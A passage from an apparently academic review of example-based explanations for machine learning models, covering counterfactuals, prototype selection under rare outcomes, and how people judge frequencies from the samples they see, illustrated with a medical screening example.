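The first counterfactual has a lower income than the applicant, and the fourth has nearly double the applicant's income. Someone who read each change as a requirement would conclude that the applicant should earn both less and more. The loan grade improves in all four, which suggests that it matters most. A reader who saw only the fourth would probably have attributed the changed decision to income.

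*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people benefit from several counterfactuals despite the extra information. In a laboratory study with a loan scenario, 112 people saw either one counterfactual or several, and some had help comparing them. Those who saw several did better on questions testing their understanding and were more satisfied. This is the most direct evidence for showing more than one.

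Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), describes the aids for comparison. The interface arranged the counterfactuals as a grid of cards, highlighted what was distinctive about each and guided users through a comparison. The evidence for these aids is weaker than that for showing several counterfactuals. Bove and colleagues found encouraging signs in people's written answers about understanding, and the thesis calls the aids promising for satisfaction.

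The questionnaire covered what the explanations were, what effect changes would have, and the possibility of more than one counterfactual. People who had seen several counterfactuals may have found the last topic easier for that reason alone. The study compared one counterfactual with several, so it doesn't show how many a person can use before extra ones become a burden.

### One change for a whole group

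A doctor who reviews many cases flagged by a model may see a different counterfactual beside each. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, propose explaining similar cases with the same counterfactual change. The idea came from dairy farmers testing a model that predicts udder infections. When the model predicted that several cows with similar cell counts would fall ill, the farmers thought they would learn more about the pattern of illness in the herd from a common explanation.

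The method starts with a case and its nearest neighbours that have the same output, five cases in all. It generates a counterfactual for each and finds which features change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases with the other output, tries them on all five cases, and keeps the values that change the output in the most cases.

In the screening example, take three flagged patients.

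| Patient | Marker | Weight lost | Highest marker without a flag | With a marker of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 4 kg | 50 | not flagged |
| B | 58 | 3 kg | 55 | not flagged |
| C | 66 | 2 kg | 60 | not flagged |

A marker of 50 works for all three patients, so the doctor has one number to remember instead of three. However, she would need the three separate numbers to see that the cut-off depends on weight loss. Using 50 for everyone also lowers patient C's marker by 16 points, when 6 would be enough.

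Warren and colleagues tested the method by asking 207 people to predict whether a model would classify a person's income as above or below $50,000. In training, participants made 40 predictions and saw the model's answer and a counterfactual after each. They then predicted 40 new cases without help. Every counterfactual changed two features. One group saw separate counterfactuals, another saw group counterfactuals, and a third saw group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

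| | Separate | Group | Group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the test | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Improvement from training to test, in percentage points | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Satisfaction, summed over eight questions | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |

Warren and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements" in understanding. Their main analysis found no effect of the type of counterfactual on accuracy (p = 0.84), and the groups of participants didn't clearly differ in how much they improved (p = 0.20). The claim relies on a further test, which found a rising trend from separate counterfactuals to group counterfactuals to group counterfactuals with a hint (p = 0.013). However, the average score for group counterfactuals was slightly lower with the hint than without it.

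Warren and colleagues point out that participants were already right about 80% of the time in training, which left little room for improvement. The model had also classified all the people described in the study correctly, so participants could do well using what they already knew about incomes. Since every group saw counterfactuals and feedback, the general improvement from training to test may have come from practice.

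The order of the cases may matter. Participants saw them in random order, so similar cases were sometimes far apart. Accuracy in training tended to be higher for groups of cases that appeared closer together, especially when people had the hint. This is weak evidence because there were only eight groups, but a hospital could easily show similar patients' cases one after another.

### How people change a case themselves

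The methods so far assume that a good counterfactual changes as little as possible. Delaney and colleagues examined this assumption by asking people to make their own counterfactuals. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The students knew both the network's label and the correct one, and used a drawing tool to edit each image so that the network would label it correctly. Half the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. Another five students edited 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

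The team compared the results with counterfactuals from four algorithms. On the digits, people changed the images much more than three of the algorithms did, including the one based on Wachter's formula. The fourth, which uses a model that generates whole images, made changes about as large as people's or larger. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the three algorithms made.

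People's versions were also more typical of the correct class. The network assigned them an average probability of 94% for that class, compared with 62% for versions from Wachter's formula. They were also closer to prototypes chosen by MMD-critic, by the network's measure of similarity. When the network misclassified a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

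This is a good reason to doubt minimal changes for images, since a reader can't learn from a change they can't see, but it is weaker evidence about explanations in general. The students had to help the network label the image correctly without seeing how it responded to their edits, so a large and obvious correction was the safest choice. The team also averaged everyone's edits to each image before comparing them with the algorithms, which removes differences between individuals and may make the result look more typical.

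The study also did not test which counterfactuals teach people most. Warren and colleagues cite a paper by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) whose title reports better learning from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones in an abstract task. A large, typical change also serves a different purpose from a small one. An unflagged patient with a marker of 20 and no weight loss is a clear example of someone the model classifies as healthy, but the doctor needs a record close to the boundary to find out where the model starts flagging patients.

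### The changes people prefer

When the reader is the person the model has judged, closeness has another weakness, because equal distances can require very unequal effort. Raising an income by a tenth of its range may be far harder than borrowing less. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore measure distance with personal weights:

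weighted distance = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ,

where wᵢ is how hard a particular person finds it to change feature i.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application, and chose between two changes that would reverse the decision. They chose the one with the smaller unweighted distance about 64% of the time. Distances that used weights the researchers had set for everybody predicted people's choices less well than unweighted distances. One participant, for example, preferred changing jobs to asking for a smaller loan.

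The main study interviewed 41 participants twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, they chose between pairs of changes in 25 scenarios, and the team used these choices to estimate personal weights. In the second, they chose the option with the smaller personally weighted distance 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on how much they would change a feature. One participant would reject any credit score above 780, because reaching such a score would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference to participants' choices.

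Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits into a model that first rejects unacceptable changes and then picks the remaining change with the smallest weighted distance. They report an accuracy of 84%, but that is 27 of 32 choices, from the same data they used to develop the model. They acknowledge that the model needs an independent test.

Estimating the weights also takes a lot of the person's attention. Someone who makes 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals has looked at 50 of them before receiving a personalized one. Showing two or three varied counterfactuals may take less attention to find one the person will accept.

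### Advice for the applicant, understanding for the doctor

A counterfactual can give the person affected by a decision advice on how to change it, which researchers call recourse, or it can help the decision-maker understand the model. A counterfactual that is useless for one purpose may be valuable for the other. In the bail data that Mothilal and colleagues used, one counterfactual changed only a defendant's race, from African-American to Caucasian, and the model no longer predicted that she would reoffend. The defendant can't use this as advice, but a judge deciding whether to trust the model should see it.

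Advice also has to account for how one change affects another. In the income data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible to follow, mostly because they added a degree without making the person any older. For the doctor, even an impossible change can be informative. The 58-year-old can't become ten years younger, but changing only her age shows whether the model uses it.

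Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how well counterfactuals work as advice in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had ratings in four skills, and participants chose up to four courses to improve those skills. The new application had to succeed, and the student had to be ready as soon as possible.

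In the first experiment, 100 people worked with two types of explanation: counterfactuals, which listed skill ratings that would have led to acceptance, and "reason codes", which ranked the three most important skills. The model had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, the student could take the courses suggested by the counterfactual within two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two.

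| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters when the timetable suited the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

The success rates were similar, but people with a counterfactual tended to follow it closely even when a faster route existed. Most still preferred the counterfactual. In a later experiment with 102 people, two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes did. But when the timetable didn't suit the advice, students still had to wait longer with counterfactuals than with reason codes.

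The second counterfactual therefore helped people reach the goal, but they still followed the examples to some extent. This may be because people can't tell from two combinations of ratings which skills count most. The participants were advising imaginary students, and people planning their own lives might look harder for alternatives.

Evidence about people who make decisions is more mixed. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which judges assessing defendants before trial at first misinterpreted counterfactuals, then eventually ignored them and relied on their own expertise. In another study they cite, clinicians and laypeople assessing a physical condition accepted fewer wrong AI assessments with counterfactuals than with feature-based explanations. Delaney and colleagues describe a simulated app for insulin treatment. Its users followed its advice even when it was wrong, and its explanations,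 including counterfactual ones, didn't help them predict the right treatment.

A reasonable display for the doctor with the 58-year-old patient would contain two counterfactuals, one with a lower marker and one with less weight loss, and a note that either change alone would remove the flag. The note would keep her from reading the two as contradictory or thinking that both changes are needed. She would then know roughly what the flag depends on, but not whether the flag is right.

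## How selection methods treat a rare outcome

Only 1% of the screened patients are ill, so if the software picks eight past patients at random, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that none of them is ill. The table shows this probability for two other kinds of patient, and the number of random patients the doctor would have to see for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of a given kind.

| Kind of patient | Share of all patients | Chance that eight random patients include none | Number needed for a 95% chance of one |
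|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.75% | 62% | 51 |
| Ill | 1% | 92% | 299 |
| Ill but not flagged | 0.2% | 98% | 1,497 |

People with limited attention won't read 299 records to find one ill patient. A selection algorithm should be more likely than random sampling to include such a patient, but algorithms that try to match the data can be less likely to, because leaving out a class of 1% is the most accurate way to represent the whole dataset with only a few prototypes.

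### Fifty healthy patients first

MMD-critic, the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for prototypes distributed like the data. Suppose the patients form two tight clusters, one with the 99% who are healthy and one with the 1% who are ill. Any two patients in the same cluster have a similarity of 1, and any two in different clusters have a similarity of 0. If j of the m equally weighted prototypes are ill, the three terms of the squared discrepancy are:

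- among the data, 0.99² + 0.01²
- between data and prototypes, −2 × [0.99 × (1 − j/m) + 0.01 × j/m]
- among the prototypes, (1 − j/m)² + (j/m)².

They add up to (0.99 − (1 − j/m))² + (0.01 − j/m)². These two squares are equal, so

MMD² = 2(j/m − 0.01)².

The discrepancy depends only on how far the share of ill prototypes is from 1%.

| Prototypes | With no ill patient | With one ill patient |
|---|---|---|
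| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.4802 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0265 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 51 | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A single healthy patient already represents the data almost perfectly by this measure. Including one ill patient in a set of m prototypes improves the set only if 1/m is closer to 0.01 than zero is, which requires more than 50 prototypes. Including a second ill patient improves it only if there are more than 150.

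Criticisms could include an ill patient sooner. If all the prototypes are healthy, the witness function is 0.01 for an ill patient and −0.01 for a healthy one. MMD-critic ignores the sign, so the two tie, but *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) selects the points with the largest values, so its first criticism would be an ill patient. With either method, ill patients would come after any larger group of healthy people that the prototypes miss. For example, if 5% of the patients were healthy athletes with unusual blood values and no prototype resembled them, each would score about 0.05.

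### Letting the weights differ

ProtoDash weights its prototypes, so it can give the ill patient less importance than the healthy one. With the two tight clusters, its first prototype is a healthy patient with a weight of 0.99. A second healthy patient would add nothing, because the first already accounts for all of her similarity to the data. An ill patient has a mean similarity of 0.01 to the data and none to the first prototype, so ProtoDash picks her second, with a weight of 0.01. The two weighted prototypes match the data exactly.

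This works only because one healthy patient can stand for all the others. Real healthy patients vary, so suppose instead that two different patients of the same class have a similarity of 0.6. After p healthy prototypes, the part of another healthy patient's similarity that they leave unaccounted for is about

0.2376 / (0.4 + 0.6p).

For an ill patient the figure is 0.00604. The healthy figure stays larger until the set contains 65 healthy patients.

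| | Position of the first ill patient if each class is uniform | Position if patients within a class vary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (MMD-critic) | 51st | 51st |
| Learned weights (ProtoDash) | 2nd | 66th |

ProtoDash uses the extra prototypes to describe the variety among the healthy, which accounts for far more of the data than the illness does. When it finally selects an ill patient, she gets about 0.6% of the total weight, so software that shows only the most heavily weighted prototypes would still leave her out. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), which presents ProtoDash, selected prototypes this way in a test on handwritten digits, where it does little harm because the digits are about equally common.

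Arslan, Allix and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Prototypical Explanations for Undersampling Imbalanced Datasets*, used ProtoDash to summarise 5,110 health records, 249 of them from stroke patients, with 17 prototypes, and 19,084 simulated transactions, 187 of them fraudulent, with 24. If each class's share of the prototypes matched its share of the data, the first set would contain 0.8 stroke patients on average and the second 0.2 frauds. Arslan and colleagues wanted the prototypes for training models, and added them to training sets that other methods had already balanced, because prototypes don't preserve the balance between classes.

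Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *UniPROT*, object to learned weights for different reasons. They argue that minority classes usually get low-weight prototypes, weighted prototypes are hard to interpret, and uneven emphasis can bias perception. Their method gives every prototype the same weight and looks for the set that must move the least distance to match the data. They report that it represents minority classes better on imbalanced image collections without harming accuracy on the majority.

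Equal weights would not have this effect for a doctor who reads six records. Suppose the healthy and ill clusters are a distance D apart, 1% of patients are ill, and j of the m prototypes are ill. The average distance needed to move the prototypes onto the data is then D × |j/m − 0.01|. With fewer than 50 prototypes, this is again smallest when none of them are ill. Chanda and colleagues also use their method to select training data for language models. Equal weights may help there, because a training set can contain far more than 50 examples, but still fail a person with little time.

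### Why a rare class is hard to typify

Even if the software reserves a place for an ill patient, it has few patients to choose from. *PRECISe* (Ganatra and Goel, 2024) describes a collection of about 1,100 eye scans in which only 66 show the most severe grade of diabetic retinopathy. A hospital that screens 1,000 people for an illness with 1% prevalence would have ten ill patients. If the illness has three forms, the software might have to choose the typical case of one form from only two or three people.

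Errors in the records also do more damage to a small class. Suppose the hospital wrongly records 1% of its healthy patients as ill. Those 99 people would make up almost half of the 199 patients recorded as ill. Wrongly recording 1% of the ill patients as healthy would add only one ill patient to thousands of healthy ones.

In fraud detection, many of the errors go in that second direction. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) worked with the Dutch insurer Achmea on a model trained on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which 129 were labelled as fraud. The company estimated that as many as 5% of insurance policies are fraudulent. If that held for these policies, about 2,000 would be fraudulent, and more than nine in ten of them would have the wrong label. A prototype of the labelled frauds would then show the kind of fraud the company catches,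 which may differ from most fraud.

The labelled frauds didn't resemble one another much either. Collaris and colleagues plotted the policies so that similar ones appeared close together, and the frauds were scattered evenly among the rest. They concluded that fraud comes "in all shapes and sizes" and that no subset of policies is more likely to contain it. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a two-dimensional plot of 49 features can hide groups that a model could find. But the plot still suggests that the centre of the fraud class would poorly represent its members.

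### When ordinary patients look like outliers

A rare class usually also overlaps with the common one. In *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* (2022), an early version of the journal article *Understanding Imbalanced Data* (2024), Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues sort the members of every class into four groups by how many of each member's five nearest neighbours belong to the same class. They find these neighbours using the features a neural network has learned. They then show the medoid of each group, so a person can get an overview of a class from four pictures.

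The same rule treats rare and common classes very differently. Of the patients the screening model flags, 14% are ill. The table shows how the rule would sort these patients if each of their neighbours also had a 14% chance of being ill.

| Group | Neighbours of the same class | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 or 5 | 0.2% | 85% |
| Border | 2 or 3 | 14% | 14% |
| Rare | 1 | 38% | 0.2% |
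| Outlier | 0 | 47% | under 0.01% |

Nearly half the ill patients would count as outliers because healthy patients outnumber them, although their illness may not be unusual. If the software looked for a typical ill patient only among the "safe" ones, it would have almost nobody to choose from, and the few it found might be so obviously ill that the doctor didn't need a model.

Dablain and colleagues note that outliers in a common class may be noise or mislabelled images that developers should consider removing. In a rare class, they add, the network may have had too few examples to learn what sets the class apart, so it places ordinary members among other classes. A doctor who sees the word "outlier" on an ill patient's record can't tell which explanation applies.

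Class size is only one source of difficulty. A study of five image collections found that accuracy tended to fall as classes got smaller, but not steadily, and attributed the unevenness to overlap between classes, subgroups within them and noise. A small class that is distinct from the others may be easier to represent with examples than a larger one that overlaps with them.

Methods that choose examples by their influence on a prediction tend to do the opposite, because they favour difficult cases. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines a class outlier as a training case on which the model has a high loss, and shows that such cases reappear as explanations for many different predictions. In one test, on photographs of dogs and fish, the images that most methods showed most often were ambiguous, and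 even a person would struggle to classify them.

They compared four methods, including ordinary influence and Barshan's relative influence, which suppresses cases that affect the whole model. In another test, they planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as "every message in French is spam", and checked whether the examples shown were related to the rule. Each method gave two examples per prediction.

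| | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the examples to the new case (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Overlap between the examples for two different cases (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Share of examples relevant to the planted rule | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Relative influence gave more similar and more varied examples, but it mostly failed to reveal the rule. Messages that followed or broke the rule had high losses, so the method treated them as outliers and left them out. Nematov and colleagues conclude that outliers can help explain other ambiguous cases, and that simply removing them is a mistake.

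They didn't vary how common the classes were, but a rare outcome should make the problem worse. If the screening model gives a flagged patient a 14% probability of illness, the loss is −ln 0.14, or about 2.0, if she turns out to be ill and about 0.15 if she turns out to be healthy. The loss for an ill flagged patient would be about 13 times that for a healthy one, even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. A method that suppresses high losses would tend to remove ill patients, starting with the 20 the model missed.

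### Reserving places for the ill

The simplest remedy is a quota for each class, such as three ill patients and three healthy ones. Methods that search for prototypes among the leaves of decision trees often work this way, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) mentions variants that allow the quotas to differ. The designer could also run the selection separately within each class, so that the software compares ill patients only with other ill patients, or weight each patient by the harm of misdiagnosing her.

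Weighting by harm may still leave the doctor without an ill patient, although it sounds like the most principled method. Under the values used earlier for biopsies, failing to biopsy an ill patient loses 0.9 units and an unnecessary biopsy loses 0.1. Each ill patient would therefore count nine times as much as a healthy one, which raises the ill class from 1% of the total weight to 8.3%. With two tight clusters and equal weights on the prototypes, MMD-critic would then choose its first ill patient as the seventh prototype, so a doctor who reads six would not see one. If missing an illness were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, half the prototypes would be ill patients.

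This weighting is easy to apply with methods that choose cases from one collection to represent another, because the designer only has to change the target collection. The experiments on *SPOT*, for example, used source and target collections with different shares of each class.

| Remedy | Ill patients among six | What the examples stop conveying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | what an ill patient looks like |
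| Quota of half | 3 | how rare the illness is |
| Separate selection within each class | as many as the designer asks for | how far ill and healthy patients overlap |
| Weighting by harm, 9 to 1 | 0 | how common each kind of patient is |
| Weighting by harm, 99 to 1 | 3 | how common each kind of patient is |

A quota can make the illness seem far more common than it is. Collaris and colleagues had a similar problem with charts. They had so few fraud cases that they could not show a histogram without rescaling it, and they warned that rescaling could mislead the expert.

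Selecting examples within each class can also hide how much the classes overlap. The most central ill patient may have the same record as hundreds of healthy people, and the selection would not reveal this. One ill and one healthy prototype suggest that the classes are easy to tell apart, even though 86% of the model's flags are false alarms. The designer could combine the quota with Bien and Tibshirani's penalty for covering cases of another class, but that favours patients who are unusually easy to diagnose.

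When examples are chosen with weights based on harm, the doctor can't tell whether a patient appears because there are many like her or because mistakes about her are serious. The weights also depend on somebody's judgement of how serious a missed illness is, and a doctor who would judge differently can't see that judgement in the examples.

All these remedies depend on which classes the designer thinks of. If three ill patients are drawn at random from the 100, about half the time none of them will be among the 20 the model missed, so a doctor who wants to know whom the model misses needs prototypes reserved for those patients. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, raise the same concern about demographic groups, since prototypes drawn mainly from the majority may not be informative for anyone else. If a tenth of the ill patients belonged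 to an ethnic minority in which the illness looked different, the first of them would appear only as the sixth prototype when prototypes are chosen to match the ill class. Every new quota takes more of the doctor's attention, and four groups with two patients each already make eight records.

### Prototype reservation in medical images

Ganatra and Goel build the quota into their network, PRECISe. It classifies an image by its distance to prototypes that it learns during training, and it can display those prototypes as pictures. An earlier design by Li and colleagues required every training image to lie close to some prototype, and every prototype to lie close to some training image. According to Ganatra and Goel, this puts all the prototypes around the majority class when the data are imbalanced. PRECISe therefore reserves a fixed number of prototypes for each class and compares them only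 with images of that class.

They tested it on chest X-rays of children, with two prototypes per class, and on breast ultrasound images, with three per class. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| | Ordinary network | Prototypes without reservation | PRECISe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, overall accuracy | 89.5% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Ultrasound, overall accuracy | 69.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
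| Malignant tumours recognised, after training on fewer than 35 images | 8.7% | 44.4% | 52.4% |

Reserving prototypes added less than a percentage point to overall accuracy, and most of the improvement over the ordinary network appeared with either kind of prototype. The benefit was clearer for malignant tumours when training images were scarce. But these scores are weak evidence of how good the explanation is, because a network can classify well using prototypes that are useless to a reader. For example, it may be able to recognise an image of disease just by its distance from a typical healthy image.

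The imbalance was also mild. The largest class in each collection had roughly three to four times as many images as the smallest, whereas the screening example had 99 healthy patients for each ill one. In the X-ray collection, the rare class was the healthy one. PRECISe can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital couldn't use it to explain a black-box model it had already bought.

Ganatra and Goel tried reserving one to five prototypes and kept the number that gave the highest accuracy. They acknowledge as a limitation that no medical professionals evaluated the system. They also caution that users may need specialist knowledge to interpret the explanations, because these rest on the similarity of whole images. It is unknown whether a doctor who sees two pneumonia prototypes and two healthy ones would predict the model's output any better.

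### Past cases beside a fraud alert

Showing similar cases avoids part of this problem, because the search starts from a case the model has already flagged. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display built for Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. It shows an alert as a point in a scatter plot, surrounded by the most similar past transactions, which are coloured by whether they turned out to be fraud. If most of the neighbours were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert.

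One study tested several measures of similarity with simulated users, whose confidence in an alert was the share of frauds among its neighbours, weighted by closeness. On a bank's data, comparing how much each feature had contributed to the model's score worked better than comparing the features themselves, and gave the best results. Simulated users who instead weighted all neighbours equally always did worst.

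On the fraud data, users also typically needed about 20 neighbours before their confidence ranked alerts better than the model's score did. The screening example suggests why so many may be necessary. If each neighbour of a flagged patient has a 14% chance of being ill, the nearest three will often all be healthy, and there is still a 5% chance that all of the nearest 20 will be. A few neighbours therefore provide little information about any one alert when true cases are rare even among the alerts.

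An analyst can take in 20 coloured dots, but 20 full records would be far too much to read. The display leaves out the details of each case and shows only the fact that bears most on whether the alert is right. This seems sensible for somebody who has to process many alerts, though it teaches the analyst less about how the model works.

Four fraud analysts tried the system and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions. A study at Achmea gives reason to be cautious about such ratings. Collaris and colleagues showed five fraud experts there explanations based on features and rules, not on past cases. The explanations differed on which features were important, but the experts trusted them and didn't question them even when the researchers prompted them to.

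Weerts and colleagues also suggest reducing the store of past cases by sampling or by choosing prototypes, but they leave for future work how over- or undersampling a rare class would affect users' decisions. The effect could be large. If the hospital kept all its ill patients but only one in ten of the healthy ones, the share of ill patients among the flagged cases in the store would rise from 14% to 62%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient who was probably healthy would then see neighbours who were mostly ill.

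### Counterfactuals into a sparse class

Counterfactual examples are harder to find for unflagged patients than for flagged ones. For a flagged patient, the software needs a similar record without a flag, and it has 9,425 real ones to guide it. For an unflagged patient, it needs a similar record with a flag, and it has only 575, or 100 if the counterfactual should resemble someone who was really ill. Counterfactuals for unflagged patients matter to a doctor who suspects that the model has missed an illness and wants to know what would have made it raise a flag.

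The usual measures of plausibility become unreliable when the target class is small. *NICE* (2021) notes that nobody can measure plausibility directly and lists several substitutes, including the distance to the nearest training cases. If there were 99 healthy patients for each ill one, and both groups were spread over the same range, the nearest ill patient would be about ten times as far away as the nearest healthy one with two features, and about three times as far with four. The real difference is probably smaller because ill patients are normally more concentrated, but a threshold that works well for healthy counterfactuals could still reject many reasonable ill ones.

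*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) instead uses the mean distance to all training cases in the target class. This measure has a weakness if the illness has several forms. The five ill patients from earlier have marker readings of 20, 30, 60, 70 and 80. A counterfactual with a reading of 30 matches one of them exactly, but its mean distance to the five is 26 points. A reading of 52, which none of them has, scores 21.6 and therefore counts as more plausible. With so few cases, adding or removing a single patient could also change the scores noticeably.

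Delaney and colleagues describe methods that try to make a counterfactual representative of its class by moving it towards a prototype. In a rare class, this gives the counterfactual the prototype's flaws. Suppose the software has to show what would make the model flag a healthy 31-year-old. If the only ill prototype is a 66-year-old with a high marker, the counterfactual will probably have a high marker too, and the doctor won't learn that severe weight loss would also have raised a flag.

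*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) recommends using real past cases because they are plausible. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, say that good ones are rare in most datasets, and they propose adapting the few that exist with feature values from other real cases. In the screening example, an unflagged patient has about one-sixteenth as many candidates as a flagged one.

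Most of those candidates are also false alarms. If the software finds the real flagged patient who is most like an unflagged one, the flagged patient is probably healthy. The pair still illustrates well where the model draws its line, but the doctor could easily mistake it for a comparison between a healthy person and an ill one.

No published experiment seems to have compared the two directions for how realistic the counterfactuals are or what people learn from them. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Clinicians could judge how realistic counterfactuals of both kinds are, without knowing how the software made them, and then predict the model's output for new patients. Until then, the software could at least show beside each counterfactual how many real patients resemble it and how many of those were ill.

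## What people infer about frequency from the cases they see

A small set of records can't show a doctor both what ill patients look like and how rare the illness is without some further help. If the software reserves places for ill patients, the illness seems common. If it shows patients in their true proportions, she will probably not see anyone who is ill.

### The same flags in different displays

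Suppose the software shows 20 ill patients and 20 healthy ones, chosen at random within each group. The model flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, so on average it flags 16 of the ill patients shown and one of the healthy ones. Sixteen of these 17 flags are right, or 94%. Among all 10,000 patients, only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or 14%.

Every record in the display is accurate. The display even gives the right idea of how often the model flags ill people and how often it flags healthy ones. The error comes entirely from the mix of the two groups, as the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) makes clear:

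PPV = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π)).

Here s is the share of ill patients the model flags, f is the share of healthy patients it flags, and π is the share of patients who are ill. The model determines s and f, but the designer of a display chooses π.

| Share of ill patients among the cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% (the true share) | 14% |

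A compromise between a balanced and a proportional display does not help much. With four ill patients among 40, a flag still looks right about two times in three. If the 40 patients are drawn at the true rate of illness, there is a 67% chance that none of them is ill. A balanced display can also be more misleading than average by chance, since there is a 36% probability that none of its 20 healthy patients is flagged, which would make every flag the doctor sees correct.

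The designer could instead balance the display by the model's output, showing 20 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones. The table compares the average results.

| | All 10,000 patients | 20 ill, 20 healthy | 20 flagged, 20 not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 94% | 14% |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 5% | 5% | 46% |
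| Share of patients who are ill | 1% | 50% | 7% |

The display balanced by flag shows the doctor roughly how far to trust a flag, but it also suggests that the model catches nearly every ill patient and flags almost half of the healthy ones. Each display gives the right impression on some questions and a badly wrong one on others, and the doctor can't tell from the records which are which.

### People trust the sample they see

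She would make no mistake if she noticed how the software had chosen the patients and corrected for it. Psychologists have studied whether people do this, though with statistical judgements rather than explanations of a model. *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments* (Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1999) compares two ways of collecting cases. People can sample by the predictor, which here would mean looking at flagged and unflagged patients and checking who is ill, or by the criterion, which would mean looking at ill and healthy patients and checking who has a flag.

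When people sampled by the predictor, they judged quite accurately how likely the criterion was, given the predictor. When they sampled by the criterion, their samples strongly over-represented the rare event, and they overestimated its probability. Their judgements generally followed the statistics of their samples, but they did not understand how their way of sampling had shaped those statistics. Two further experiments supported this interpretation, one in which people chose freely between the two ways of sampling and one in which they judged directly how appropriate different ways were.

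Psychologists already knew that people often overestimate the probability of a rare event when something seems to point to it, and the traditional explanation was that people give base rates too little weight. Fiedler and colleagues attributed much of the error to the sample instead. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases*, Fiedler's broader 2000 statement of the theory, argues that people lack the "metacognitive ability" to understand and control for how a sample came about. It offers this as an alternative explanation for several well-known biases, including base-rate neglect.

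If the theory is right that people read their samples accurately, the doctor should be able to estimate how often a flag is right, without any calculation, from a display of flagged patients in the right proportions. But the balanced display should mislead her. The error in people's judgements was smaller than the distortion in their samples, so she might estimate that 80% of flags are right rather than 94%, still far above the true 14%.

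Unlike Fiedler's participants, who could see how they were sampling, the doctor usually can't see how her examples were chosen, so she has even less chance of correcting for the selection.

### Rare events learned from a few draws

A proportional display has the opposite danger, because people who learn about a rare event from a small sample may treat it as rarer than it is. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use vaccination as an example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common childhood vaccine. Their doctor knows this figure too, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, so the doctor and the parents may disagree about the risk.

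In the experiment, 100 students in Haifa each chose between two gambles in three of six problems. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money. The table shows three of the problems, with outcomes in points.

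| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of 4, otherwise nothing | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

In the first two problems, the rare event is a large win, and in the third it is getting nothing. Students who learned by clicking chose as if the rare event hardly mattered, whether it was good or bad, while students who read the descriptions tended to choose as if it mattered more than its probability justified.

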